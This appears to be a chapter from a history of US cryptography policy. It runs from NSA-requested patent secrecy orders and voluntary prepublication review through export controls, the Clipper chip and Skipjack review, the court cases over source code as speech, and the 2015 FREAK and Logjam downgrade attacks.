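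### The cipher device and the voice scrambler

In October 1977 a foundation that managed patents for the University of Wisconsin applied to patent a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the university's Milwaukee campus. On 21 April 1978 Davida received a secrecy order that the NSA had requested.

Davida told the House Committee on Government Operations that he first heard of the order in a phone call that several students waiting in his office overheard. He now had to name everyone he had sent his technical report to. The departmental secretary might have mailed it to anyone who asked, and he had put some of the material in a grant proposal to the National Science Foundation (NSF). He worried that if the contents spread, he would have to prove he hadn't leaked them.

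Werner Baum, the chancellor at Milwaukee, asked the NSF for help. A local newspaper reported the story, the *New York Times* picked it up, and on 15 June Davida received a one-paragraph notice that the order had been lifted. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, told the journal *Science* that the order had been a bureaucratic error. The material had already appeared in the open literature, and a middle manager had made the decision without review.

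Inman denied that the agency had interfered with academic freedom. He said nobody would have considered a secrecy order if Davida had published in a journal instead of applying for a patent. He was right about the law, because the Act reaches only people who apply for patents. But this made the law look rather strange, since it could silence an inventor who wanted to sell a cipher but not a professor who published the same cipher for anyone to use. Davida replied that most of any profit would have gone to the university, which could have spent it on research.

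At about the same time, the NSA obtained a secrecy order on a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios. Carl Nicolai and two other inventors in Seattle had applied for the patent in October 1977 and planned to market the device. Nicolai publicly accused the agency of a general plan to limit Americans' privacy, and the Patent Office lifted the order on 11 October 1978. The inventors received their patent in February 1980.

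Inman later said he had asked for this order because his reviewers disagreed about whether the scrambler was a threat, and he thought the agency should err on the side of national security in doubtful cases. He also said the reviewers had followed a new procedure, introduced after the publicity over Davida, but this is hard to reconcile with the dates, since this order and Davida's went out at about the same time. His reason for dropping the order is less clear.

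He complained that the dispute had helped to sell the scrambler. The inventors' publicist could argue that if the NSA wanted to restrict it, people ought to buy it. A secrecy order that becomes public is in effect an announcement without release. It is fairly believable, because a codebreaking agency does not want to advertise other people's ciphers. In this case buyers would have read too much into it, since the NSA's own experts disagreed about whether the device was dangerous.

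The agency then required a board of senior employees to approve every request for a secrecy order. By 1980 only seven of its orders were in force, six of them on cryptographic inventions more than 40 years old.

### An order on work already presented

A similar mistaken secrecy order followed in 1987, this time at the Army's request. It covered a way for people to prove their identity without revealing the secret that identifies them. When someone reads out a card number or types a password, a dishonest shop or an eavesdropper can copy it and use it later. Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, of the Weizmann Institute in Israel, designed a zero-knowledge proof that prevents this and is fast enough for a card with a small chip.

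A simplified version works with the same small numbers as the earlier RSA example. Everyone uses a public product of two primes, here 33. The cardholder's secret number is 5, and the matching public number is 4, because 5² × 4 = 100, which leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 33. To start the proof, the card picks a random number, say 7, and sends the remainder of 7², which is 16. The shop's terminal then chooses at random between two requests:

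- It can ask for the random number. The card sends 7, and the terminal checks that 7² leaves a remainder of 16.
- It can ask for the random number times the secret. The card sends the remainder of 7 × 5, which is 2, and the terminal checks that 2² × 4 = 16.

An impostor can prepare an answer to either request but not to both, because anyone who had both answers could calculate the secret from them. An impostor therefore has a one in two chance of passing each round, and about a one in a million chance of passing 20. The shop sees only one answer per round, and because each round uses a fresh random number, that answer reveals nothing about the secret.

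Finding the secret from the public number is as hard as splitting the product into its primes, so a real system would use a product of about 150 digits. Susan Landau notes in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* that the scheme was about a hundred times faster than identification based on RSA.

The three Israelis, who had done the research in Israel with Israeli money, applied for a US patent on 9 July 1986. That summer they lectured on the work in Israel, Europe and the United States, and presented it at two large conferences in California. They also submitted a paper for a conference to be held in New York in May 1987. On 6 January 1987, three days before the six-month period ended, the Patent Office issued a secrecy order. The order required them to warn every American who had heard about the work of the penalties for disclosure, and to give the office the names of all the foreigners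 they had told.

Landau traces the order to the words "potential military applications" in the patent application. Because of that phrase, the Patent Office had to show the application to all the defence agencies, and the Army's reviewers didn't know that the work was foreign or already public. Shamir wrote to the organizers of the New York conference, who told colleagues. Several scientists at Bell Labs made telephone calls, some computer scientists contacted the NSA, and a *New York Times* reporter prepared a story. The order was lifted within two days, although Shamir did not hear officially for another month and a half. The official reason for lifting it was that the inventors were not American.

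Shamir believed that the NSA had got the order lifted, and thanked the agency in his New York talk. It declined to comment. If he was right, the NSA's reasons may have had little to do with the invention. By then researchers were voluntarily sending it their papers, and a public quarrel could have led them to stop.

None of these three orders kept anything secret for long. Two came too late, and the third was lifted after less than six months. They are probably unrepresentative of secrecy orders in general, because outsiders don't hear about the orders that work.

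### What secrecy cost inventors in the Second World War

In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), the economist Daniel Gross studied a much larger sample, the about 11,200 patent applications that the Patent Office put under secrecy orders during the Second World War. He notes that the orders were most common in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The office withdrew nearly all of them together at the end of the war, so Gross could see what became of inventions that had been secret for different lengths of time.

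An application from 1940 could have been secret for five years, while one from 1945 might have been secret for only a few months. If secrecy slows later work, other inventors should have made less use of the older inventions. Gross measured this by counting later patents that cited the secret ones. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019) reports that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15 percent more citations than those filed in 1940. This figure alone isn't conclusive, because inventors were working on different problems in 1945, some of which may have been more useful in peacetime. A natural check is to make the same comparison among ordinary patents.

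Gross (2023), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, finds that firms that received orders also shifted their patenting away from the affected classes of technology, and that the shift lasted until at least 1960. Firms may have learned to avoid fields where the government might take control of the results. They may also have lost their lead in those fields while they could not sell anything.

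Secrecy also limited commercial use. David Pelton Moore had invented an explosive bound with rubber, and in 1955 the United Mine Workers were interested in paying for its production. He applied for a patent because he expected deals. In March 1956 he received a secrecy order, and the union lost interest. The order ended after about a year, but when the House committee published its report, Moore was 102 and still in court over the government's alleged use of his invention.

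Against these costs, Gross finds that the wartime orders do seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view. He can't estimate the value of that secrecy from his data, since nobody knows what Germany or Japan would have done with the inventions. His results are also difficult to apply to cryptography after 1977. The wartime orders covered large parts of whole industries, where patents were a reasonable measure of progress. Cryptographers mostly built on each other's papers, which the Act did not cover.

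### Inman's appeal

Inman thought this was a serious gap in the law. In January 1979, in what he called an unprecedented public speech, he warned an association of military communications specialists that academic researchers might rediscover the methods the NSA used to read foreign messages, and that other countries would then improve their ciphers. He also warned that researchers might publish principles the United States used in its own equipment, which would help foreign codebreakers. He said he could give no details without exposing secrets.

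He said that any restriction should apply only to a central core of critical information, and that the government should bear the burden of proof, accept court review and fully compensate anyone who lost money. But a few months earlier he had told *Science* that the NSA would like powers similar to those in atomic energy law, under which the government could classify any American's work.

Scholars could not check Inman's warning, just as users of DES could not check IBM's assurances about the S-boxes. In March 1980 he gave Congress slightly more detail, testifying that none of the public researchers' ideas so far had been new to the government. The NSA's experts were worried because they knew where their own work had led, and they feared that the same researchers might reach those results in ten years.

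That forecast was good. In 1990, Biham and Shamir began publishing their work on differential cryptanalysis, an attack IBM had kept secret since 1974 for much the reason Inman gave. But if the government was years ahead of everyone else, as his evidence indicated, the public work of the 1970s had threatened its secrets less than the disputes suggested.

Davida and the historian David Kahn appeared alongside Inman and opposed any limits on research. Inman had suggested controlling applications more strictly than theory. Davida answered that there was often little difference between the two in computer science, because anyone with a microprocessor could quickly turn a published procedure into a working cipher machine.

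### The quarrel over research grants

The NSA also tried to influence research before anyone had results to publish. In April 1977 two of its officials visited the NSF, suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control over all cryptographic work, and objected to the foundation's grants in the field. The NSF's staff had looked for such a directive two years earlier and found none that applied to research. One of the visitors then remarked that they would have to get a law passed.

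The NSF agreed to send the NSA any proposals on cryptography for comment on their technical quality. Three weeks later an NSA official thanked the NSF for agreeing to consider the security implications as well. John Pasta, who ran the NSF division concerned, told his superiors that he had not agreed to this and did not feel qualified to do it.

In August 1980 the NSF told Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA, by phone that it would not fund parts of his proposed research. When he asked why, he learned only that it was an "interagency matter". Inman called the next day and offered NSA funding instead. Adleman refused. He had applied to a civilian foundation, and he wondered what would happen if the NSA funded his work and then wanted to classify it.

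Inman told *Science* that his agency simply wanted to fund the research itself, and that Adleman's proposal was good. But Wallerstein reports that Inman gave another reason in his letters to the NSF about Adleman and Ronald Rivest, which was that open publication of the probable results would seriously harm national security. Both reasons may have been true, but researchers who heard only the first had grounds for suspicion.

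The NSF approved Adleman's grant that December with a new condition. He had to tell the foundation about any results that might need classification and let it review them, which could delay publication by up to 60 days. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to the wording. It saw no need for a rule because it already sent all its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. The NSF and MIT agreed on different language, and Rivest received his grant in September 1981.

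### The study group and its scheme

Davida's secrecy order and Inman's call for a dialogue led the American Council on Education, an association of universities, to set up a Public Cryptography Study Group, funded by the NSF. Its nine members first met in March 1980. They included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators, the NSA's general counsel and Davida himself. The chairman, Werner Baum, had been Davida's chancellor at the time of the order.

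The group had to decide whether to restrict research over a danger it could not examine, because its members had no security clearances and did not ask for any. The NSA's counsel proposed that they accept provisionally, on faith, that public cryptography could sometimes harm national security. In May 1980 they voted seven to one to consider a system of restraint on that basis and to decide later whether they wanted one. They had not seen a 1978 Justice Department opinion on whether export controls on cryptographic research were constitutional. Cipher Deavours, a mathematician who observed the May meeting, complained that few members knew any cryptology and that some had consulted for the NSA.

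They first considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because they couldn't assess the need for secrecy and partly because they expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system. The scheme they recommended in 1981 worked as follows:

1. After consulting the professional societies, the NSA announces which areas of research it wants to see.
2. Authors in those areas may send it a manuscript at the same time as they submit it to a journal.
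3. The NSA replies promptly and, as far as it can, explains any changes, deletions or delays it would like.
4. An author who disagrees can ask for the opinion of a five-member committee, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
5. The author and the journal may then do as they please.

Davida alone dissented. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary. He also thought the NSA was wrong to see open research as the greater risk, because banks and businesses were increasingly exposed to electronic spying and needed better ciphers from the researchers whom the agency wanted to slow down.

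### How many papers the NSA objected to

Wallerstein, writing for the National Academies in 1982, counted about 46 papers that had gone through the procedure. The NSA found security problems in two and reached an agreement with the authors in both cases. Landau counts 35 papers by 1982, also with two requests for changes. By January 1988 researchers had submitted more than 500. The agency would no longer give exact figures but said it had asked for changes in a small number. At least one researcher had decided not to publish after a request from the NSA.

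These papers' share of the field is hard to determine. Wallerstein put total output at under 100 papers a year from a few dozen researchers, so 46 was a large part of the total. But researchers who expected an objection could avoid one by not submitting their papers, and theirs may have been the work the NSA most wanted to see. Some researchers may also have avoided sensitive topics. Landau reports that some computer scientists felt even voluntary submission had a chilling effect, although the suppression many feared around 1980 did not happen.

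The NSA also had doubts about the review system. Authors sent their papers to journals and to the agency at the same time, so referees might read a dangerous result before the agency had finished reviewing it. The agency most feared a "blockbuster", a paper with a radical breakthrough that the review system missed altogether. It expected this to become more likely as private companies drew more people into the field.

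### Merkle's ciphers

In 1989, review before publication was tested in a case involving Ralph Merkle, whose work had been at issue in the Meyer letter affair. Merkle, now at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, had designed two ciphers, Khufu and Khafre, and a hash function. DES was meant for special chips and ran slowly on ordinary computers because it shuffled single bits. Merkle's designs worked on groups of 8 and 32 bits, which computers handle easily, so software could encrypt data quickly and cheaply.

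On 28 June John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco, mentioned rumours of the new ciphers in a post on a discussion network, titled *Ralph Merkle's new cryptosystems*. Two weeks later, in *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*, Gilmore (1989) wrote that Merkle had called that day to say Xerox would not let him submit the paper to a journal. By Gilmore's account, one of Xerox's divisions sold a lot to the NSA, and the agency had threatened to take its business elsewhere. Xerox had decided against publication for business reasons, although no law allowed the NSA to prevent it.

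Gilmore had a copy of the paper and, as he pointed out, sold nothing to the NSA. He sent it over the network to more than 8,000 sites around the world, Markoff (1989) reported in *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*. Markoff confirmed that the NSA had asked Xerox to limit circulation on national security grounds, but the account of the commercial threat depends on the word of Gilmore, who strongly opposed the agency's request.

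Under the study group's scheme, the author made the final decision and a committee was available to hear disagreements. Merkle wanted to publish, but the NSA had approached his employer, Xerox, and he had no committee to turn to when Xerox said no. The request still failed to keep the paper secret, because one outsider had a copy and no reason to fear the agency.

The objection also drew far more attention to the paper than publication in a journal would have. Within a few years, Biham and Shamir used differential cryptanalysis to attack both Khafre and the hash function. Potential users could then learn of the weaknesses, which would have been much less likely if Xerox had kept the designs to itself.

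### Why there was so little conflict

By 1988, Landau thought relations between the NSA and theoretical computer scientists were fairly comfortable. Review before publication may have worked because it was voluntary and narrow, so researchers had little reason to resist. Or it may have worked only because very few papers contained anything the NSA wanted to stop.

The small number of objections fits the second explanation better. The NSA objected to about one paper in 20, and would presumably have objected to the same ones under a compulsory scheme. Inman's testimony also supports this explanation, because he said that public researchers had so far found nothing new to the government. With so few papers in dispute, almost any arrangement that answered authors promptly might have looked successful.

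The voluntary design helps explain why people sent in 500 papers. They only had to mail a copy, they could publish without waiting, and they could ignore the NSA's answer. But their cooperation probably also depended on how seldom the NSA objected, and they might have stopped submitting if it had objected to half the papers.

The two explanations can be told apart only in cases where the NSA strongly wanted silence and the author strongly wanted to publish, and hardly any are on record. At least one researcher gave in to an NSA request, which suggests that a request alone had some force. Merkle's paper appeared despite one. Differential cryptanalysis was the closest thing to a major breakthrough in this period, and it came from Israel, where the American system of voluntary review gave the NSA no leverage over the researchers.

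The law review article *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* argued that the scheme had failed and called for legislation. Whether it failed depends largely on the standard used. The scheme could not guarantee that a dangerous paper would be stopped, which was what the NSA most wanted, but it did give the agency an early look at several hundred papers. Landau suspected that this was very valuable to the NSA, because the easiest way to follow competing researchers' work was to have them send it in.

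Wallerstein doubted that the arrangement would suit other sciences. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and a single agency with the skill to judge their papers and a direct interest in the results. He thought that in a larger field the government would find it much harder to tell which papers were dangerous.

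## Export controls and the Clipper chip, 1991 to 2015

In the 1980s the NSA could follow much of public cryptography by reading the papers that researchers sent it. By the early 1990s software companies wanted to build encryption into ordinary programs and sell them worldwide, and reviewing papers could do little to stop that. No law prevented Americans from using strong encryption within the United States, but the arms export law that Joseph Meyer had cited in his 1977 letter allowed the government to refuse to let companies export it.

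### What needed a licence

The Arms Export Control Act gave the State Department control over exports of everything on the US Munitions List, which included equipment and software that could keep information secret and technical data about cryptography. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes a system that companies found slow and unpredictable. Officials could take as long as they liked to decide on an application and could refuse it for classified reasons, and the applicant could not challenge the decision in court. The Commerce Department kept a separate list of goods with both civilian and military uses. After a single review of a product on that list, the company could usually sell it abroad without asking again.

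The State Department gradually let several kinds of product move to the easier Commerce list. Products that only checked passwords or signatures had all moved by 1990. Banks could get strong encryption for money transfers, and American firms could usually get a licence to equip their own foreign offices. For most other software, the important change was a 1992 agreement with the Software Publishers Association. It let a mass-market program move to the Commerce list if the program used one of two ciphers, RC2 or RC4, with a 40-bit key. If the program used a public-key system to agree on that key, the system's modulus could be at most 512 bits.

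The council's committee could find no analysis behind the 40-bit figure and thought it was probably a political compromise. Many outsiders assumed that the NSA would never approve the export of anything it couldn't easily break. If they were right, every approval revealed something about what the agency could read. The committee pointed out that people who reasoned this way could never accept any exportable key length as adequate. But the outsiders were almost certainly right that the NSA could easily break 40-bit keys, because amateurs could soon break them too.

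The committee concluded that officials wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption and to see and influence what companies were developing. The second purpose explains why they claimed control even over products that contained no encryption but had an interface that let customers add it.

The controls also weakened encryption inside the United States. Supporting two versions of a program is expensive, so many companies sold everyone the version they could export. Netscape sold a browser in shops that had strong encryption, but offered only a 40-bit version over the internet. Most of its American users downloaded the weaker version because it was more convenient. The FBI told the committee that export controls may well have slowed the spread of encryption at home, where no law restricted it.

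### Trying every key

In 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, found the 40-bit key to a message encrypted by Netscape's software. He used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers for eight days. A few months later an MIT student did the same with a single $83,000 graphics computer, which tested about 830,000 keys a second. At that rate it could try all 2⁴⁰, or 1.1 trillion, possible keys in 15 days, and on average it would find the right one in half that time. If the computer did nothing else for three years, each key it found would cost about $580.

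Each additional bit doubles the work. The table compares the student's computer with a machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built for less than $250,000 in 1998 to search for DES keys. That machine tested about 90 billion keys a second. The times are for trying every key, assuming each machine tests keys for any cipher at the same speed.

| Key length | Number of keys | Student's computer, 1996 | DES machine, 1998 |
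|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 15 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2,750 years | 9 days |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 46 billion years | 430,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ years | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

A 56-bit key would therefore have defeated the student but not a small organization with some money. Faster computers make much less difference to a 128-bit key. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, each extra bit delays an attacker by 18 months, so compared with a 40-bit key, a 56-bit key adds 24 years and a 128-bit key adds 132.

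### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the government offered companies a way to export strong encryption, as long as it could still read the messages. The Clipper chip encrypted phone calls with Skipjack, an NSA cipher with an 80-bit key. Matt Blaze, who then worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, describes the system in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011).

Each chip had its own permanent key, and two government agencies each held half of the information needed to reconstruct it. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data called the law enforcement access field, which contained its serial number and a copy of the call's key encrypted under the permanent key. Police who tapped the line could read the serial number, ask the two agencies for their parts of the permanent key, and use it to recover the call's key.

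AT&T had planned to sell a telephone device that used DES. The government persuaded it to switch to Clipper and agreed to buy many of the new devices, which cost more than $1,000 each. AT&T then recalled the DES version. No other company built a full product around Clipper.

Skipjack was classified, so the government was asking the public to rely on a cipher that nobody outside the government could examine. It had done something similar with the unexplained tables in DES, and many people still distrusted those tables. This time it offered to let outside experts study the cipher and report on it, much as outside reviewers would vouch for results found by AI in 2026. NIST invited eleven people, on the condition that they obtain security clearances and keep the design secret, and six declined.

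The five who accepted knew the field well, but some were not very independent. Ernest Brickell worked at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory. David Maher worked at AT&T, on the telephone device that would use the chip. Stephen Kent already knew some of the NSA's classified ciphers, and Walter Tuchman had defended IBM's secret design rules for DES at the 1976 workshop. The fifth was Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University.

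### What the panel checked

The panel first met in June 1993 and published its findings five weeks later. In *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (1993), Brickell, Denning and colleagues say they didn't have time for an evaluation like the NSA's, which had involved dozens of people, many of them for at least a year. They concentrated instead on how the agency had designed and tested the cipher. Its designer explained every feature to them, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team told them he believed that trying every key was the only way to break it.

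The reviewers also ran tests, with help from NSA staff and suggestions from Martin Hellman. Skipjack's output looked random, and they found no way to use differential cryptanalysis to break it faster than by trying every key. They checked two keys that might have been unusually weak, all zeros and all ones, and neither was. Like the outside tests of DES, these tests could have exposed a clumsy design but probably not a deliberately hidden weakness.

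Brickell and colleagues concluded that there was no significant risk of anyone finding a shortcut, or of anyone breaking Skipjack by exhaustive search in the next 30 to 40 years. A Skipjack key is 24 bits longer than a DES key, and if costs halve every 18 months, 24 halvings take 36 years. Trying every Skipjack key would therefore cost as much in 2029 as trying every DES key did in 1993.

That comparison was reassuring only if DES was safe in 1993, which the panel assumed because nobody had demonstrated a break. The $1 million machine that Wiener designed soon afterwards would have found a DES key in an afternoon. By the panel's reasoning, a machine at that price would find a Skipjack key just as quickly in 2029. An agency with a billion dollars could do the same about 15 years earlier, because having a thousand times the budget is equivalent to halving the cost of computing ten times. Thirty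 to forty years was probably a reasonable estimate of how long Skipjack would resist criminals, but it was too long for the richest governments.

The government had asked the panel to assess the cipher. The panel decided to also examine the access field, the stored keys and the chip's resistance to tampering, because users depended on those too. But engineers were still designing parts of the system, so the panel left that work for a later report and publicly vouched only for the cipher, the one component that was finished.

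### The flaw in the access field

The NSA gave Blaze a sample of a related product, a card for encrypting email and files, and agreed that he could publish whatever he found. He wanted to know how the system forced people to send the access field. A receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it received a valid field, but it didn't have the sending chip's permanent key, so it could not check that the field contained the right information. It could only check a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the rest of the message setup.

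A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values, so about one meaningless field in 65,536 would pass the check. In 1994 Blaze showed that a user could find such a field by trial and error and then communicate with Skipjack's full protection, while the police got nothing useful. The *New York Times* reported the flaw on its front page before he had formally published it.

NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* correctly noted that the flaw did not expose anyone's messages. It quoted Blaze's remark that a 28-minute delay was too long for setting up a phone call. This was a good defence of the telephone device but a weaker one of the card he had tested, because people can often wait half an hour to send an email. NIST added that anyone who wanted to avoid surveillance would find it easier to use another encryption product, a point critics of Clipper had been making for a year as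 an argument against the whole scheme.

The agency also said that government researchers had known users could defeat the access feature and had accepted the risk, but it cited no earlier disclosure. If the researchers did know, they made a design decision that mattered to every police force and left an outsider to explain it to the public.

Blaze's result also undermined one of the two reasons for keeping Skipjack secret. The panel had said that anyone who knew the cipher could build devices that worked with Clipper phones but lacked a proper access field. Blaze bypassed the access field without knowing how Skipjack worked. His work did not affect the other reason, which was to protect the NSA's design techniques.

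Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without his work, partly because the stored keys would have tempted thieves, and partly because Clipper required an expensive chip when software could encrypt for almost nothing.

### Skipjack in public

The NSA declassified Skipjack in June 1998, after the government had abandoned Clipper. Eli Biham, Adi Shamir and several colleagues published their first observations within days. Within months, Biham, Shamir and Alex Biryukov had found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds. They looked for differences between messages that could never occur, whereas their earlier work on DES had followed unusually likely ones. Any guess at part of the key that implied two messages had produced an impossible difference had to be wrong, and with enough messages they could rule out almost every wrong guess.

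The attack was only slightly faster than trying every key, and it did not work on all 32 rounds. The panel was therefore right about the cipher people used. But cryptographers prefer a margin larger than one round, and nobody could have learned from the panel's report how small the margin was. The panel probably didn't know either, since this method of attack was new to the public in 1998. The small margin could mean that the NSA had been careless, or that it understood the cipher well enough to use exactly as many rounds as it needed.

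The panel's assurance had some value because its five members had seen the whole design and knew it might one day become public. Missing an outright trap door would have badly damaged their reputations. But their conclusion about shortcuts rested largely on the NSA's account of its own work. The review therefore gave people who distrusted the agency little beyond the knowledge that five experts had found its account convincing, and those who trusted the agency hardly needed a review. Once the design was published, outside cryptographers learned more about Skipjack in a few months than the panel's review had shown.

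### The move to the Commerce Department

The government continued to use export permission to promote stored keys, which it now called key recovery. In late 1996 it moved non-military encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's control. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, companies could then export 56-bit software without key recovery, but only if they submitted a plan for developing and selling products that had it. In effect, the government was allowing keys 16 bits longer than before, for two years, in exchange for a promise to build something like Clipper into later products.

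### Code in books and on disks

Export controls applied to people who gave software away as well as to companies. In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP, a free program that let ordinary people encrypt email with public-key cryptography. Others put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors began investigating him in 1993 for exporting munitions without a licence.

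It was far from clear that he had exported anything. The National Research Council could find no formal document specifying whether the exporter was the person who put a program on an American server or the foreigner who downloaded it. In a 1994 letter, the State Department suggested one acceptable precaution. The server's owner could change the directory's name every few minutes and display the current name beside a notice that the software was only for people in the United States and Canada.

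The prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges, so no court decided whether Zimmermann had broken the law. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code (the text programmers write) as a printed book, which anyone could export. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages to rebuild a later version of the program.

Philip Karn, an engineer at Qualcomm, tested this distinction. In 1994 the State Department told him that he could freely export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that contained complete encryption programs. It then told him that a disk with the same programs needed a licence. The rule may have delayed people who didn't want to type in a few pages of code, but it probably could not have stopped a foreign government.

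Karn sued, and in March 1996 a federal judge in Washington ruled against him. The judge assumed that source code could be speech but held that the government was regulating the disk for what it could do, not for the ideas on it. He also held that the law barred courts from reviewing what the State Department put on the Munitions List. An appeals court sent the case back after the Commerce Department took over encryption export controls, and the case ended without a ruling on the main question.

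As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote Snuffle, a program that turned a hash function into a cipher. Export rules restricted ciphers but not hash functions, so he had shown that a short piece of code could turn something exportable into something restricted. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish Snuffle.

In 1996 a federal judge in California ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get permission before speaking. Officials had no deadline and no clear standards, and an applicant they refused could not go to court. In May 1999 an appeals court agreed by two votes to one, though only for source code in a scientific setting like Bernstein's. That September the court withdrew the decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government changed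 its rules before they could, and the case ended in 2003 after officials said they would not enforce the new rules against Bernstein's work.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department said he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing such programs but needed a licence for most of the software itself. In 1998 a judge ruled against Junger on the grounds that code is mainly a tool for performing tasks. In April 2000 an appeals court reversed the ruling and held that the First Amendment protected source code, since programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back without deciding whether national security could still justify the controls.

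Two appeals courts had treated source code as speech, but only the decision in Junger's case remained in force. The Supreme Court never took up the question. The cases also left open how far the protection extended to compiled programs, which computers can run but people can hardly read. Nor did they settle whether a licensing system with clear standards and quick court review would have been lawful.

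### Counting foreign products

Software companies argued instead that export controls sent customers to foreign competitors without keeping encryption from anyone. The National Research Council thought this was partly true. Foreign encryption products were plentiful, and major powers designed their own ciphers. But most of the foreign products only encrypted. People were more likely to use encryption when it was built into a word processor or a browser, and very few foreign companies sold such products. American firms made more than half of the world's information technology sales, so limiting their exports did slow the spread of encryption.

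The committee could not say how much this cost them, because a customer who bought elsewhere might have disliked the price, and one who expected licensing trouble might never have asked for a bid. Estimates of the affected market ran from a few hundred million dollars a year, counting only specialized security products, to many tens of billions, counting every product that might include encryption. The committee couldn't narrow that range to within a factor of 100.

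In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999), Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than DES. The total was 149 higher than in December 1997, but the researchers searched mainly on the web and asked for suggestions on mailing lists, so some of the increase may reflect a better search. A group that lobbied against the controls paid for part of the work, which may explain what the researchers chose to count but gives no reason to doubt that the products existed.

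A long list of products shows that a determined foreign buyer could find encryption somewhere, but it is much weaker evidence that the encryption was good. The council's committee read the brochures for some foreign products and found bad mistakes. One British program allowed keys of a single character. A Danish program used DES but let people type the key as eight ordinary characters. If they chose only lower-case letters, there were 26⁸, or 209 billion, possible keys, about a fifth as many as for a 40-bit cipher. A survey would still list that program under DES. American products weren't necessarily better. A magazine reviewer with no training in cryptography opened protected files from four of eight American programs in less than two hours.

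Counts also don't measure sales, and one successful product can harm American firms more than eight hundred that nobody buys. Hoffman and colleagues' descriptions of individual companies are better evidence. Brokat, a German firm founded in 1994, entered internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European market. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a program that diverted traffic from 40-bit American browsers through its own 128-bit software. The controls clearly created the demand for that program. Other cases are harder to interpret. The Israeli company Check Point led the world market for firewalls, but encryption was only one feature of its products, and some of them used a 48-bit cipher designed to be exportable.

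Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the 1999 count long after the controls had eased, during a dispute over whether governments should require backdoors. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* found 865 products, of which 546 were foreign, 259 fewer than in 1999. The drop does not show that foreign makers suffered once American firms could compete freely, because both surveys give minimum figures and very few products appear in both. Schneier and his colleagues also judged quality from marketing material. They say the 1999 survey showed that export controls had done nothing to reduce availability and had put American companies at a disadvantage. The 1999 survey could not show the first of these, because nobody knows how many products there would have been without the controls, and its evidence for the second came from a handful of companies.

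### The end of the limits

On 14 January 2000 the Commerce Department published rules that let companies export strong encryption in mass-market products. The government gave up most of its power to delay the spread of encryption, but it could still see what companies were selling. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), it would still review products before they went on sale, receive reports on exports afterwards, and control sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern.

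George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* suggests that the 1999 count arguably led to the change. The dates fit, since the researchers presented their results to Congress in June and the government announced the new policy in September. But other events may also have contributed. Bernstein had won his appeal in May, and the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that several congressional committees approved bills on encryption that year. The National Research Council had recommended encouraging the wide use of cryptography in 1996.

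Police had warned that free access to strong encryption would protect criminals. Blaze looked at the official figures for 2010, a decade after the change. Investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never prevented them from getting the evidence. He thinks investigators had learned to get unencrypted messages from the computers at either end. The figures cover only legal wiretaps in the United States, so they don't measure how much foreign intelligence the NSA lost.

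### Export-grade keys in 2015

Companies no longer had to sell weak encryption after January 2000, but they had already built it into web servers all over the world, and many servers still supported it in case an old browser requested it. In 2015 researchers published two attacks, FREAK in March and Logjam in May, that exploited the 512-bit limit from the 1992 agreement.

When a browser connects to a secure website, the browser and server first agree on which ciphers to use. Modern browsers did not request export-grade keys, but an attacker who controlled the connection, perhaps through a public wireless network, could alter the request so that the server sent a 512-bit key. FREAK relied on a bug that made some browsers accept a weak RSA key they had not requested. Logjam targeted Diffie-Hellman key exchange and worked even on browsers without the bug. The server signed its part of the exchange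 but not the choice of cipher, so the browser could not detect that the attacker had changed it.

The attacker still had to break the 512-bit key. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) describe in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* how they did this for Logjam. Most of the computation depends only on the large prime number used in the exchange, and two primes served more than 92 percent of the vulnerable sites. After about a week of computing on each prime, the team could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds.

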